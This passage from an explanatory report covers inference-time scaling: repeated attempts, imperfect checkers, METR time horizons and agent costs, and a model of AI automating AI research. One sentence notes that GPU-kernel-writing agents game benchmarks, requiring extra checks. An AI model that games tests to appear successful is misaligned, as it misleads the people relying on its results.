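Doubling the parameter count raised *ν* by a factor of only about 1.6, so handling lists twice as long takes a model about 2.7 times as large. There was also little sign that larger models needed fewer tokens to get a list of a given length right. The experiment varied model size and problem size but not the amount of reasoning allowed, so it doesn't show how much a larger token budget would have helped. The models were also older and had no tools, and a model that can run a program would easily add up 500 numbers.

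### Making more attempts

Repeated attempts are easier to analyse. Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

To find how many attempts give a chance *c* of success, set this equal to *c* and solve for *k*:

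*k* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*).

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | about 7 | about 28 |
| 1% | about 69 | about 298 |
| 0.1% | about 693 | about 2,994 |

With *p* at 1%, the first 69 attempts bring the chance of at least one success to 50%, and the next 69 add only 25 percentage points. Each later attempt is just as likely to succeed, but it adds less because an earlier attempt has often already solved the problem.

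In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models make up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, an average gain of about five percentage points per doubling of attempts. The best published system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

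Several attempts with a cheap model can also cost less than one attempt with an expensive model. In the same software setup, five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs for a total of $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. This comparison assumes the user can tell which of the five attempts worked. Brown and colleagues used each project's own tests to check this, but 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same code.

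### Why averages improve more slowly

On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. Average success across a benchmark improves much more slowly because problems differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Calculated from the model's measured success rate on each problem, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

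After many attempts, nearly all the problems that remain are ones with a very small *p*. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show how this produces a power law. After *k* attempts, the unsolved problems are roughly those with *p* below 1/*k*. If the share of problems with a success rate below *x* is proportional to *x*ᵇ, then the share still unsolved is roughly proportional to

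(1/*k*)ᵇ = *k*⁻ᵇ.

If a benchmark's success rates *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failing *k* times is the integral of (1 − *p*)ᵏ over that range, which is 1/(*k* + 1). Ten attempts then leave 9.1% of problems unsolved, and 100 leave 1.0%. If *b* is 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the number of unsolved problems.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on 128 MATH problems that Brown and colleagues had given to the small Pythia models. Results on each problem followed the exponential formula, while the average across problems followed a power law. The success rates also had the long tail of very hard problems that the theory requires. The power law therefore comes from the mix of problems and is not a general law of reasoning. On a benchmark without that tail, extra attempts would solve the remaining problems much sooner.

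### Choosing among the answers

A user usually needs one answer, so a correct attempt is little use if nobody can pick it out from hundreds of wrong ones. On MATH, Brown and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They then tried to choose the right answer by majority vote, with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), or with both. The largest improvement in the accuracy of the chosen answers from the 9,900 extra attempts was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

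Voting stops helping because it finds the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. A vote among a thousand attempts is almost certain to pick that wrong answer, so it does worse than a single attempt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, conclude that the vote settles within a few dozen attempts. After that, accuracy stays near the share of problems on which the most common answer is right, and it can decline.

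Voting works better when the model is usually right. On AIME 2024, OpenAI raised o1's score from 74% with one attempt per problem to 83% with a vote among 64 attempts. A learned scoring function that chose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. These scores don't form one scaling curve, because both the number of attempts and the method of choosing an answer changed.

A programming contest shows more clearly how much selection helps. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points by choosing the programs carefully, while submitting 50 at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI let it submit 10,000 per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. It didn't have to choose among those programs because the contest's grader picked out the correct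 ones.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Most automatic checkers, such as software tests or a second language model, sometimes accept wrong answers. Suppose that a checker accepts a correct answer with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*. Among the answers it accepts, the share that are correct is

*tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so more attempts make the checker more likely to accept something but don't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. If *p* is 1%, *f* is 1% and the checker accepts every correct answer, the share of accepted answers that are correct is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0099), or about 50%.

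Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that submits one of its accepted answers at random. The probability of submitting a correct answer is the share above multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ, where *s* is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, whether right or wrong. The next table uses this formula with *p* at 1%.

| Attempts | No wrong answers accepted | 0.1% accepted | 1% accepted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
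| 10 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 60.9% | 43.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 87.7% | 50.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91.0% | 50.3% |

The quality of the checker hardly matters at ten attempts, but at 1,000 it matters more than anything else. The checker's mistakes also do more harm as questions get harder. If *p* is only 0.01%, a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers will pass about 100 wrong answers for every correct one, so a system looking for solutions this rare needs a checker that makes mistakes even less often than correct solutions appear.

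Running the checker again on the same answer helps less than one might hope, because a checker that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect in programming. They had models write programs until one passed the tests in HumanEval, a standard benchmark, and then checked that program with a much more thorough set of tests. Among programs that passed the first tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the second. As a result, some weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

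Stroebl and colleagues then gave credit for each correct program and a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests. Even when they treated compute as free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. Agents that write GPU kernels have a similar weakness, which is why NVIDIA's benchmark needs so many checks against gaming.

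A proof checker removes this ceiling. Programs such as Lean verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so *f* is effectively zero. People still have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended. If the checker sometimes fails to accept a correct proof, for example because it runs out of time, the system needs more attempts, but its ceiling is no lower.

### Where extra attempts help most

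The formula for repeated attempts also shows why the gain depends on the model's skill. If the chance of solving a problem is *c* after some number of attempts, doubling that number raises the chance to 1 − (1 − *c*)², a gain of *c*(1 − *c*). Doubling therefore adds about one percentage point when *c* is 1%, 25 points when it is 50%, and about one point when it is 99%. The score on a benchmark with problems of mixed difficulty rises more gradually, because only some of the problems have a chance near 50% at any given number of attempts.

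*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a similar pattern for inference scaling, in which returns are low when the model's basic ability is weak, high in the middle and saturated at the top. The paper summarizes theory and earlier research rather than reporting a new measurement, but the pattern fits the experiments. gpt-oss-20b gained almost nothing on school arithmetic, which it could already do, and a great deal on AIME. At the other extreme, the Pythia models tested by Brown and colleagues solved none of the programming problems in CodeContests, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Success may still have been possible, but 10,000 failures in a row would be very unlikely if a problem's *p* were above 0.03%.

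We can use the addition task from Laber and colleagues to roughly estimate when a small model with many attempts can replace a large one, assuming that success follows *e*^(−*n*/*ν*) exactly and that a perfect checker is available.

| Numbers to add | Success per attempt, 70B model | Success per attempt, 1.5B model | Small-model attempts needed to match one by the large model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
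| 100 | 76% | 2.3% | about 62 |
| 200 | 58% | 0.05% | about 1,700 |

The large model needs about 47 times as many FLOPs per token as the small one. For 100 numbers, the small model needs about a third more total compute than the large model to reach the same success rate. For 200, it needs about 36 times as much as the large model. Extra attempts can make up for a moderate lack of skill, but the compute required rises very quickly once the problem is well beyond the model's ability.

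Ruiloba Portilla found a related difference on real benchmarks between gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b, which took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per additional token. On an easier benchmark of agent tasks, the smaller model gained more, probably because it could do many of the tasks with a little more time. Better training can therefore increase the gains from inference, especially on hard problems.

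### When one success is enough

Benchmark accuracy counts every problem equally, but in practice some answers are worth far more than others. High-compute o3 cost $4,560 per puzzle, while ARC Prize says it paid people about $5. An important theorem or a new drug would easily justify spending $4,560, even though a puzzle doesn't.

With a perfect checker, another attempt is worth making as long as its chance of success, multiplied by the value of a solution, exceeds its cost. If the chance of success per attempt, *p*, were known, the expected cost of a solution would be the cost of one attempt divided by *p*. At $10 per attempt and a 0.01% chance of success, that is $100,000.

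Usually nobody knows *p* in advance, and every failure is evidence that it is low. If the chance that a problem remains unsolved after *k* attempts is *k*⁻ᵇ, the next attempt succeeds with probability of about *b*/*k*. For a solution worth *V* and attempts that cost *d* each, the point at which to stop is therefore

*k* = *bV*/*d*.

The number of worthwhile attempts rises in proportion to the value of the solution. If *b* is 0.3 and each attempt costs $10, a solution worth $1,000 justifies 30 attempts, which give a 64% chance of success. A solution worth $10 million justifies 300,000 attempts, which cost $3 million and give a chance of about 98%. Returns diminish steeply in both cases, but it is still rational to spend 10,000 times as much on the more valuable solution.

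This is the best reply to Ord's argument. A straight line on a logarithmic cost axis means that accuracy is expensive, but the accuracy may still be worth the money. The reply applies most clearly to mathematics, where a single proof can settle a question and a computer can check the proof.

OpenAI's 2026 work on matrix multiplication is a good example. The new algorithm may never speed up multiplication on a real chip, so most of its value is in settling the exponent. A laboratory might reasonably pay millions of dollars for that result, far more than any user would pay for a better answer to an ordinary question.

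Even so, a famous success doesn't by itself show that the spending was efficient. Calculating the return requires knowing how much compute the systems used on that problem and on all the others they failed to solve. If a laboratory spends $1 million on each of 50 open problems and solves one, that solution cost $50 million, even though the successful search cost $1 million.

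## Are AI agents improving mainly because more is spent on them?

The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has grown exponentially for years, but so has the computation they use on each task. If higher spending explains most of the growth, the trend will become hard to sustain once agents cost more than people who could do the same work.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, introduced the usual measure of this trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the time that human experts need for tasks the agent completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time, *h* the horizon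 and *β* how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

With *h* at two hours and *β* at 1, an agent would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, not by how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that the human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, so an experienced employee would often be quicker.

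According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year after that, so the doubling time fell from 7.6 months to 3.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) because the newest agents can do most of METR's tasks. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

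The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowing for errors in the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

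METR's headline time horizon doesn't account for cost. METR measures it by giving each agent enough tokens for its success rate to stop rising. An agent that needs $500 to complete a two-hour task gets the same credit as one that needs $1.

### Ord's case that inference explains most of the gains

Toby Ord, whose essay on logarithmic cost axes was discussed in the last section, argued in three more essays in late 2025 that AI agents are improving mainly because more is spent on them. The first, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compares two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the earlier model known as Sonnet 3.6. Sonnet 3.7 was trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to reason at length, and Ord assumes that this training started from Sonnet 3.6.

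Sonnet 3.7's scores at different reasoning lengths form a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the tokens used. Sonnet 3.6 lies slightly below that line. The vertical gap is the improvement from RL at the same number of tokens, and the rest of Sonnet 3.7's improvement over Sonnet 3.6 comes from writing more tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Share from more tokens |
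|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH benchmark, the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens. A company pays for training once, but it pays for those tokens every time someone asks a question.

The percentages are a good guide to who pays for the gain, but they are a poor guide to its cause because Sonnet 3.6 could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens without the training. Most of the improvement therefore needed both the training and the extra tokens. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning made the longer reasoning possible. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, from when reasoning was new, and Ord lacked the data to repeat it for later generations.

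### How much reinforcement learning buys

Ord's second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compares two OpenAI charts of o1's AIME score, one plotted against inference compute and the other against RL compute. Each chart covers about a 100-fold increase in compute. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, and more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

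The RL line is therefore about half as steep, so the same gain needs twice as many tenfold increases. Ord concludes that if a gain takes 100 times more inference, it takes about 10,000 times more RL. The exact figure depends on how one reads the chart. If scores rise 33 points per hundredfold increase, they rise 16.5 points per tenfold increase, so a 60-point gain would take 10^(60/16.5), or about 4,300, times more RL. A later OpenAI chart shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies about 7,400 times more RL for the same 60 points.

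Such poor returns mattered little while RL was a tiny part of training. If RL compute is a fraction *r* of pretraining compute, ten times as much RL multiplies the total training cost by

(1 + 10*r*) / (1 + *r*).

If reinforcement learning (RL) uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute by only 9%. If the two use equal amounts, as a chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4, the same increase raises the total 5.5-fold. In October 2025, Ord therefore expected at most one more cheap tenfold increase, after which companies would have to rely on inference.

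The main objection in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is that this evidence is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes of the o1 charts, and the slopes are estimated from a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. Epoch AI cites small-scale experiments in which one RL method had more than twice the slope of another. If OpenAI's slope doubled, the 10,000-fold increase in compute would shrink to 100-fold.

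RL compute and inference compute are not interchangeable either. Epoch AI points out that RL lets models do some tasks they could not have done before with any amount of inference.

### What an hour of AI work costs

Ord's third essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, examines time horizons. Ord estimates that over seven years, models grew about 4,000-fold in parameters and about 100,000-fold in tokens generated per task. Efficiency gains offset part of this, but Ord thought the cost of the best results might still have risen exponentially.

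Ord used a METR chart showing the horizon that several agents reached at different costs per task. He divided the cost at each point by the horizon to get an hourly rate. An agent that needs $240 per task to reach a two-hour horizon costs $120 an hour, the same as the human engineers on the chart.

For each agent, Ord marked a "sweet spot", where the hourly rate is lowest, and a "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot and $13 at the start of its final plateau. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from $40 to $350, well above the human rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour with a 45-minute horizon and $120 an hour with a two-hour one, so total spending rose about 25 times for a horizon only 2.7 times as long.

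Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs at both kinds of point. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend. Ord also listed several weaknesses in the evidence. The chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the cost of OpenAI's newer models from the price of o1. Some agents gave no answer until their budget had almost run out, which made their curves flat and then suddenly steep. Ord hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date, which would have tested the claim more directly.

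### The reply: AI has not become less affordable

A 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong reached the opposite conclusion using METR's data on individual runs. For each model, it compared the cost of successful runs on tasks close to the model's 50% horizon with the cost of paying a person to do the same tasks. For recent leading models, a run typically cost about 3% as much as the person, and this ratio had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

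The reply also estimated how fast horizons would have grown under a spending limit. For each task length, it multiplied the estimated chance that an agent would pass the task by the chance that a successful run would cost less than a set share of the human price. The "affordable" horizon is the longest task for which this product is at least 50%. A tight limit made the horizon shorter but hardly slowed its growth. Since 2024, horizons had doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether with no limit, a limit of a quarter of the human cost, or a limit of 1/32 of it, which is $3.75 for each hour of human work at Ord's rate of $120 an hour.

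The results differ mainly because Ord divided a spending limit by the horizon, while the reply used what agents spent. In METR's chart, a run that is unfinished at a given cost counts as a failure at that cost. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, so successes on long tasks raise it. Suppose an agent passes one-hour tasks for $1 and some four-hour tasks for $10, and its horizon is 1.6 hours. It reaches that horizon only when the limit is at least $10, which is high enough to include the four-hour successes. Ord's method then gives $10/1.6, or $6.25 an hour, although a one-hour task costs $1.

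In the real data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Under Ord's method, GPT-5 reached a horizon in that range only with a limit of more than $10. The reply estimates that the method overstated the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. An error that varies this much can also create a false trend. The reply covered more models, including newer ones, and used each model's own price where possible.

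The 3% figure is probably too low for real work. It leaves out failed runs, and at the 50% horizon an agent fails about once for every success. Each completed task therefore costs 6% of the human price if failures cost as much as successes, and 33% if they cost ten times as much. Including failures raised the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed little for most other models. A user may also have to pay someone to check which runs succeeded. If an experienced employee needs only a fifth of the time METR recorded, the ratio rises from 3% to 15%. These adjustments affect the level of the ratio more than its trend, so the reply's main conclusion is better supported than its 3% estimate.

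### Longer tasks or more spending on the same task

AI agents can use more tokens without becoming more expensive relative to people, because longer tasks usually take more work for both. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research makes this point in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). If a task is twice as long, a person paid by the hour costs twice as much, so an agent whose cost also doubles is as good a deal as before. Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for performance gains that raise the agent's cost relative to a person's.

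In an invented example, a person costs $100 an hour, and an agent starts with a one-hour horizon. The table shows two ways the agent's horizon could reach two hours.

| | Cost per task | Horizon | Human cost | Agent's share of human cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old model | $3 | 1 hour | $100 | 3% |
| Old model, larger budget | $60 | 2 hours | $200 | 30% |
| New model | $6 | 2 hours | $200 | 3% |

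The larger budget moves the old model along its frontier of cost and horizon. The company can't do this many more times, because another tenfold rise in the agent's cost relative to a person's would make it three times as expensive. The new model shifts the frontier. It costs twice as much per task as the old model did at first, but another such shift would give a four-hour horizon for $12, still 3% of the human cost.

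Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from such shifts, but illustrated the idea with made-up data. McFadyen and colleagues gave older and newer models the same token budgets, and their results support this view. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) quotes their finding that the newer models' gains came mainly from "greater task reach and reliability rather than improved efficiency". The newer models did more with the same number of tokens, although those tokens may have differed in price.

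Ord's response partly strengthened Greenblatt's case. Ord noted that at low budgets, the time horizons on METR's curves grow faster than cost, some as roughly the fifth power of compute. Fithian's result may explain part of this, since a small gain in ability can move an agent quickly through the range from 2 to 30 minutes. But Ord pointed out that newer models did not always have better frontiers. The curves for o1, o3 and GPT-5 cross, and o1 does better than the other two at small token budgets. Even when one model beats another at every budget, its sweet spot can have a higher hourly cost. Ord thought Greenblatt was "on to something" in separating a harmless kind of inference scaling from a problematic one, but doubted that the post drew the line in the right place.

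Greenblatt answered that METR's curves did not show the best an agent could do at each budget. METR gave each agent one large budget and checked what it would have finished if stopped earlier. An agent that knows it has only $5 may work differently from one stopped after spending $5 of a $500 budget. GPT-5, for example, often left part of the task until its budget was nearly gone, so its measured performance at low cost was much worse than it could have been. Ord accepted this point, which makes Ord's hourly rates less reliable and weakens the evidence from the crossing curves.

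The exchange establishes fairly well that, for METR's tasks up to early 2026, horizons did not grow because agents became more expensive relative to human labour. It remains unclear how much of the growth came from longer reasoning, because the cost ratio can stay constant while token use rises sharply if each token becomes cheaper. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord makes the broader claim that gains from every kind of compute scaling depend on exponentially growing inputs, which can't continue forever. Greenblatt's distinction doesn't refute that, since a company may need much more training compute to shift the frontier.

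The answer may also differ between benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, holding the cost of running the test fixed roughly halves the measured rate of progress.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

A new ability that is expensive at first may become cheaper. Epoch AI found that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took o4-mini about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year. Epoch AI estimates that the general trend is very roughly a 5- to 10-fold fall in cost per year.

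Even an agent that starts at Ord's highest figure, $350 an hour, would cost the same as a $120-an-hour engineer after about eight months if costs fell fivefold a year, and after less than six months if they fell tenfold. Practical use would then come months after the first demonstration, unless the initial cost gap kept growing.

The decline could slow. Part of it comes from distillation, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Below a certain size, they may also not work well as general agents. But more efficient use of chips is still adding to the supply of agents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while the total computing capacity of the world's chips grew 2.6-fold.

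### Where people are still cheaper

METR's time-horizon tasks have a clear end point, but much research does not, because a result can always be improved a little. METR (2026) therefore proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would make equal progress on the same problem. Agents usually do better below that budget and people above it.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or very roughly $2,500. It then ran several agents on a version that people had already optimised heavily. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The highest expenditure horizon was about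 $3,000, and a person with that budget would be expected to speed up training by about 1.2%.

These agents look much less impressive than a cost ratio of 3% would suggest. GPU experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so even free inference would have saved only 10–30%. METR thinks a better setup could produce the same improvements for much less money, but doubts that it would have produced larger improvements.

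## Can AI that improves AI produce exponential gains within these limits?

The best agents in METR's speedrun test made a training program roughly 1% faster for about $3,000. Such improvements can build on one another, because faster software lets the same chips do more research. But researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so each new one tends to take more work. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger.

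### A model of the feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares the two effects in a simple model. In the model, AI systems can do every part of AI research without people, and their stock of chips never grows. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double software efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need 4.5 months, so progress slows.

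If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on. The total approaches 8 months as the number of doublings grows, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite after 8 months. Real software would reach some limit first.

Forethought describes the balance with a number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If *S* is software efficiency and *R* is all the research done so far, and both start at 1, then

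*S* = *R*ʳ.

The number of AI researchers on fixed chips is proportional to *S*, so research accumulates at the rate

d*R*/d*t* = *cS* = *cR*ʳ,

where *c* is a constant. If *r* is exactly 1, *R* grows in proportion to its own size, which is exponential growth. If *r* is above 1, the percentage growth rate itself rises over time, and if *r* is below 1, it falls.

Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers work on it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes one month.

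| *r* | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 4× | 2× | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 1.35× | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 2× | 1× | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 1.6× | 0.82× | 4.8 months |
| 3 | 1.3× | 0.63× | 2.7 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. With *r* at 0.7, the first five doublings take about ten months and raise efficiency 32-fold. Forethought thinks this pace is very roughly as fast as leading AI systems were improving in 2025 from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

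The one-month starting point is a guess. Forethought estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and that a large workforce of AI researchers might cut this to a month or two. In 2025, the chips that trained a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. However, the first AI systems to match human experts may need to reason for a long time. If they need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. The loop would then start slowly and speed up as inference costs fell.

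### How large is *r*?

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought's main figure, a central estimate of 1.4 with a range of 0.8 to 2.4 (5th to 95th percentile), comes from Epoch AI's work on image recognition, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Epoch AI's other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve a kind of logic problem. A preliminary analysis suggested that *r* for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

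Forethought also roughly estimates *r* for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the US grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 4, though Forethought warns that the assumptions are questionable.

Forethought raises *r* by up to a factor of two because better training methods multiply the gains from other improvements, such as faster token generation. It allows perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measures don't capture, which gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. It then lowers this to a final range of about 0.5 to 2, because researchers made all the measured progress while their supply of compute was growing.

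That range includes both an explosion and a slowdown, although Forethought considers an explosion "at least decently likely". The result depends heavily on the two upward adjustments, which are only rough judgments. Without them, halving the image-recognition estimate to allow for fixed chips gives an *r* of 0.7, which means progress slows down.

The estimate of *r* also depends on how one measures progress. Suppose that cumulative research effort doubles every year. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, efficiency doubles 2.6 times a year, so *r* is 2.6. In small-scale pretraining experiments, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han found that efficiency grew about 1.9 times a year, which gives an *r* of 0.93. Large training runs may have gained more, but gains that appear only at large scale may not help if the stock of chips is fixed.

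This is also a reason to lower *r* for fixed chips. Each time compute grew, researchers could try ideas nobody had tested at that scale, some of which were easy to find. With no new chips, they would have to keep searching at a scale they had already explored.

If there is a limit to what software can achieve on a given set of chips, *r* can't stay high forever either, because it falls to zero as software approaches that limit. Forethought argues that the limit is probably well above human ability, since people differ greatly in ability and larger groups still achieve more than smaller ones. A limit that high makes a long period of rapid progress possible, but it doesn't show that *r* would stay above 1 during that period.

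### Putting the hardware limit into the loop

The roofline adds a limit that we can calculate. Software efficiency has two parts, how well the code uses the chip (*U*) and how little computation the algorithm needs to reach a given level of ability (*A*):

*S* = *U* × *A*.

*U* can't exceed 100%, so training that runs at 20% utilisation can gain at most fivefold from higher utilisation, or about 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5), however much the code improves. Smaller number formats could add only a few more doublings. *A* has no known upper limit.

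If kernel improvements doubled *U* every six months, *U* would rise from 20% to its 100% limit in 14 months. The trend would look exponential until then, so kernel speedups, however steady, can't show whether the loop would continue.

Better code does speed up the search for better algorithms. Suppose *r* is 0.7 for algorithms alone and engineers raise *U* from 20% to 100% all at once. The same chips can then run five times as many AI researchers, so the next doubling of *A* takes a fifth as long as it otherwise would. But each doubling still takes 35% longer than the last. After five or six more doublings, progress is as slow as it was just before the code improved.

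If *r* is above 1 for algorithms, better code makes the explosion come sooner. Whether or not it is, the long-term outcome depends on *A*. Amazon's CompoundingKernel and similar systems mostly raise *U*, so their results provide little evidence about that outcome. Results from agents that discover better training methods or model designs would be more relevant.

### Can AI labour replace chips in research?

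The basic model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and the model holds the number of chips fixed. Economists study this kind of problem with a CES production function ("constant elasticity of substitution"), which shows how far one input can replace another. With equal weights, it is

*Y* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

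where *Y* is the rate of research, *K* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is research labour. All three start at 1. If *ρ* is 1, compute and labour are interchangeable. Lower values make it harder to replace one with the other.

When *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With *K* fixed at 1, the speed of research can therefore never exceed (½)^(1/*ρ*), or 2^(−1/*ρ*), times its original rate.

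| *ρ* | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 0 | 3.2× | 32× | no limit |
| 0.5 | 4.3× | 266× | no limit |

At *ρ* = −1, the formula matches Amdahl's law for a project in which half the work speeds up. Higher values allow for some reorganisation. For example, researchers with plenty of AI labour can choose experiments more carefully and so need fewer of them.

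If the rate of research has a ceiling, progress eventually slows down whatever the value of *r*, because the amount of research done each month stops growing while each doubling of efficiency still takes more research than the last. The initial speedup could still be large. At *ρ* = −0.4, the 5.7-fold ceiling would shorten a six-month doubling time to about a month at first.

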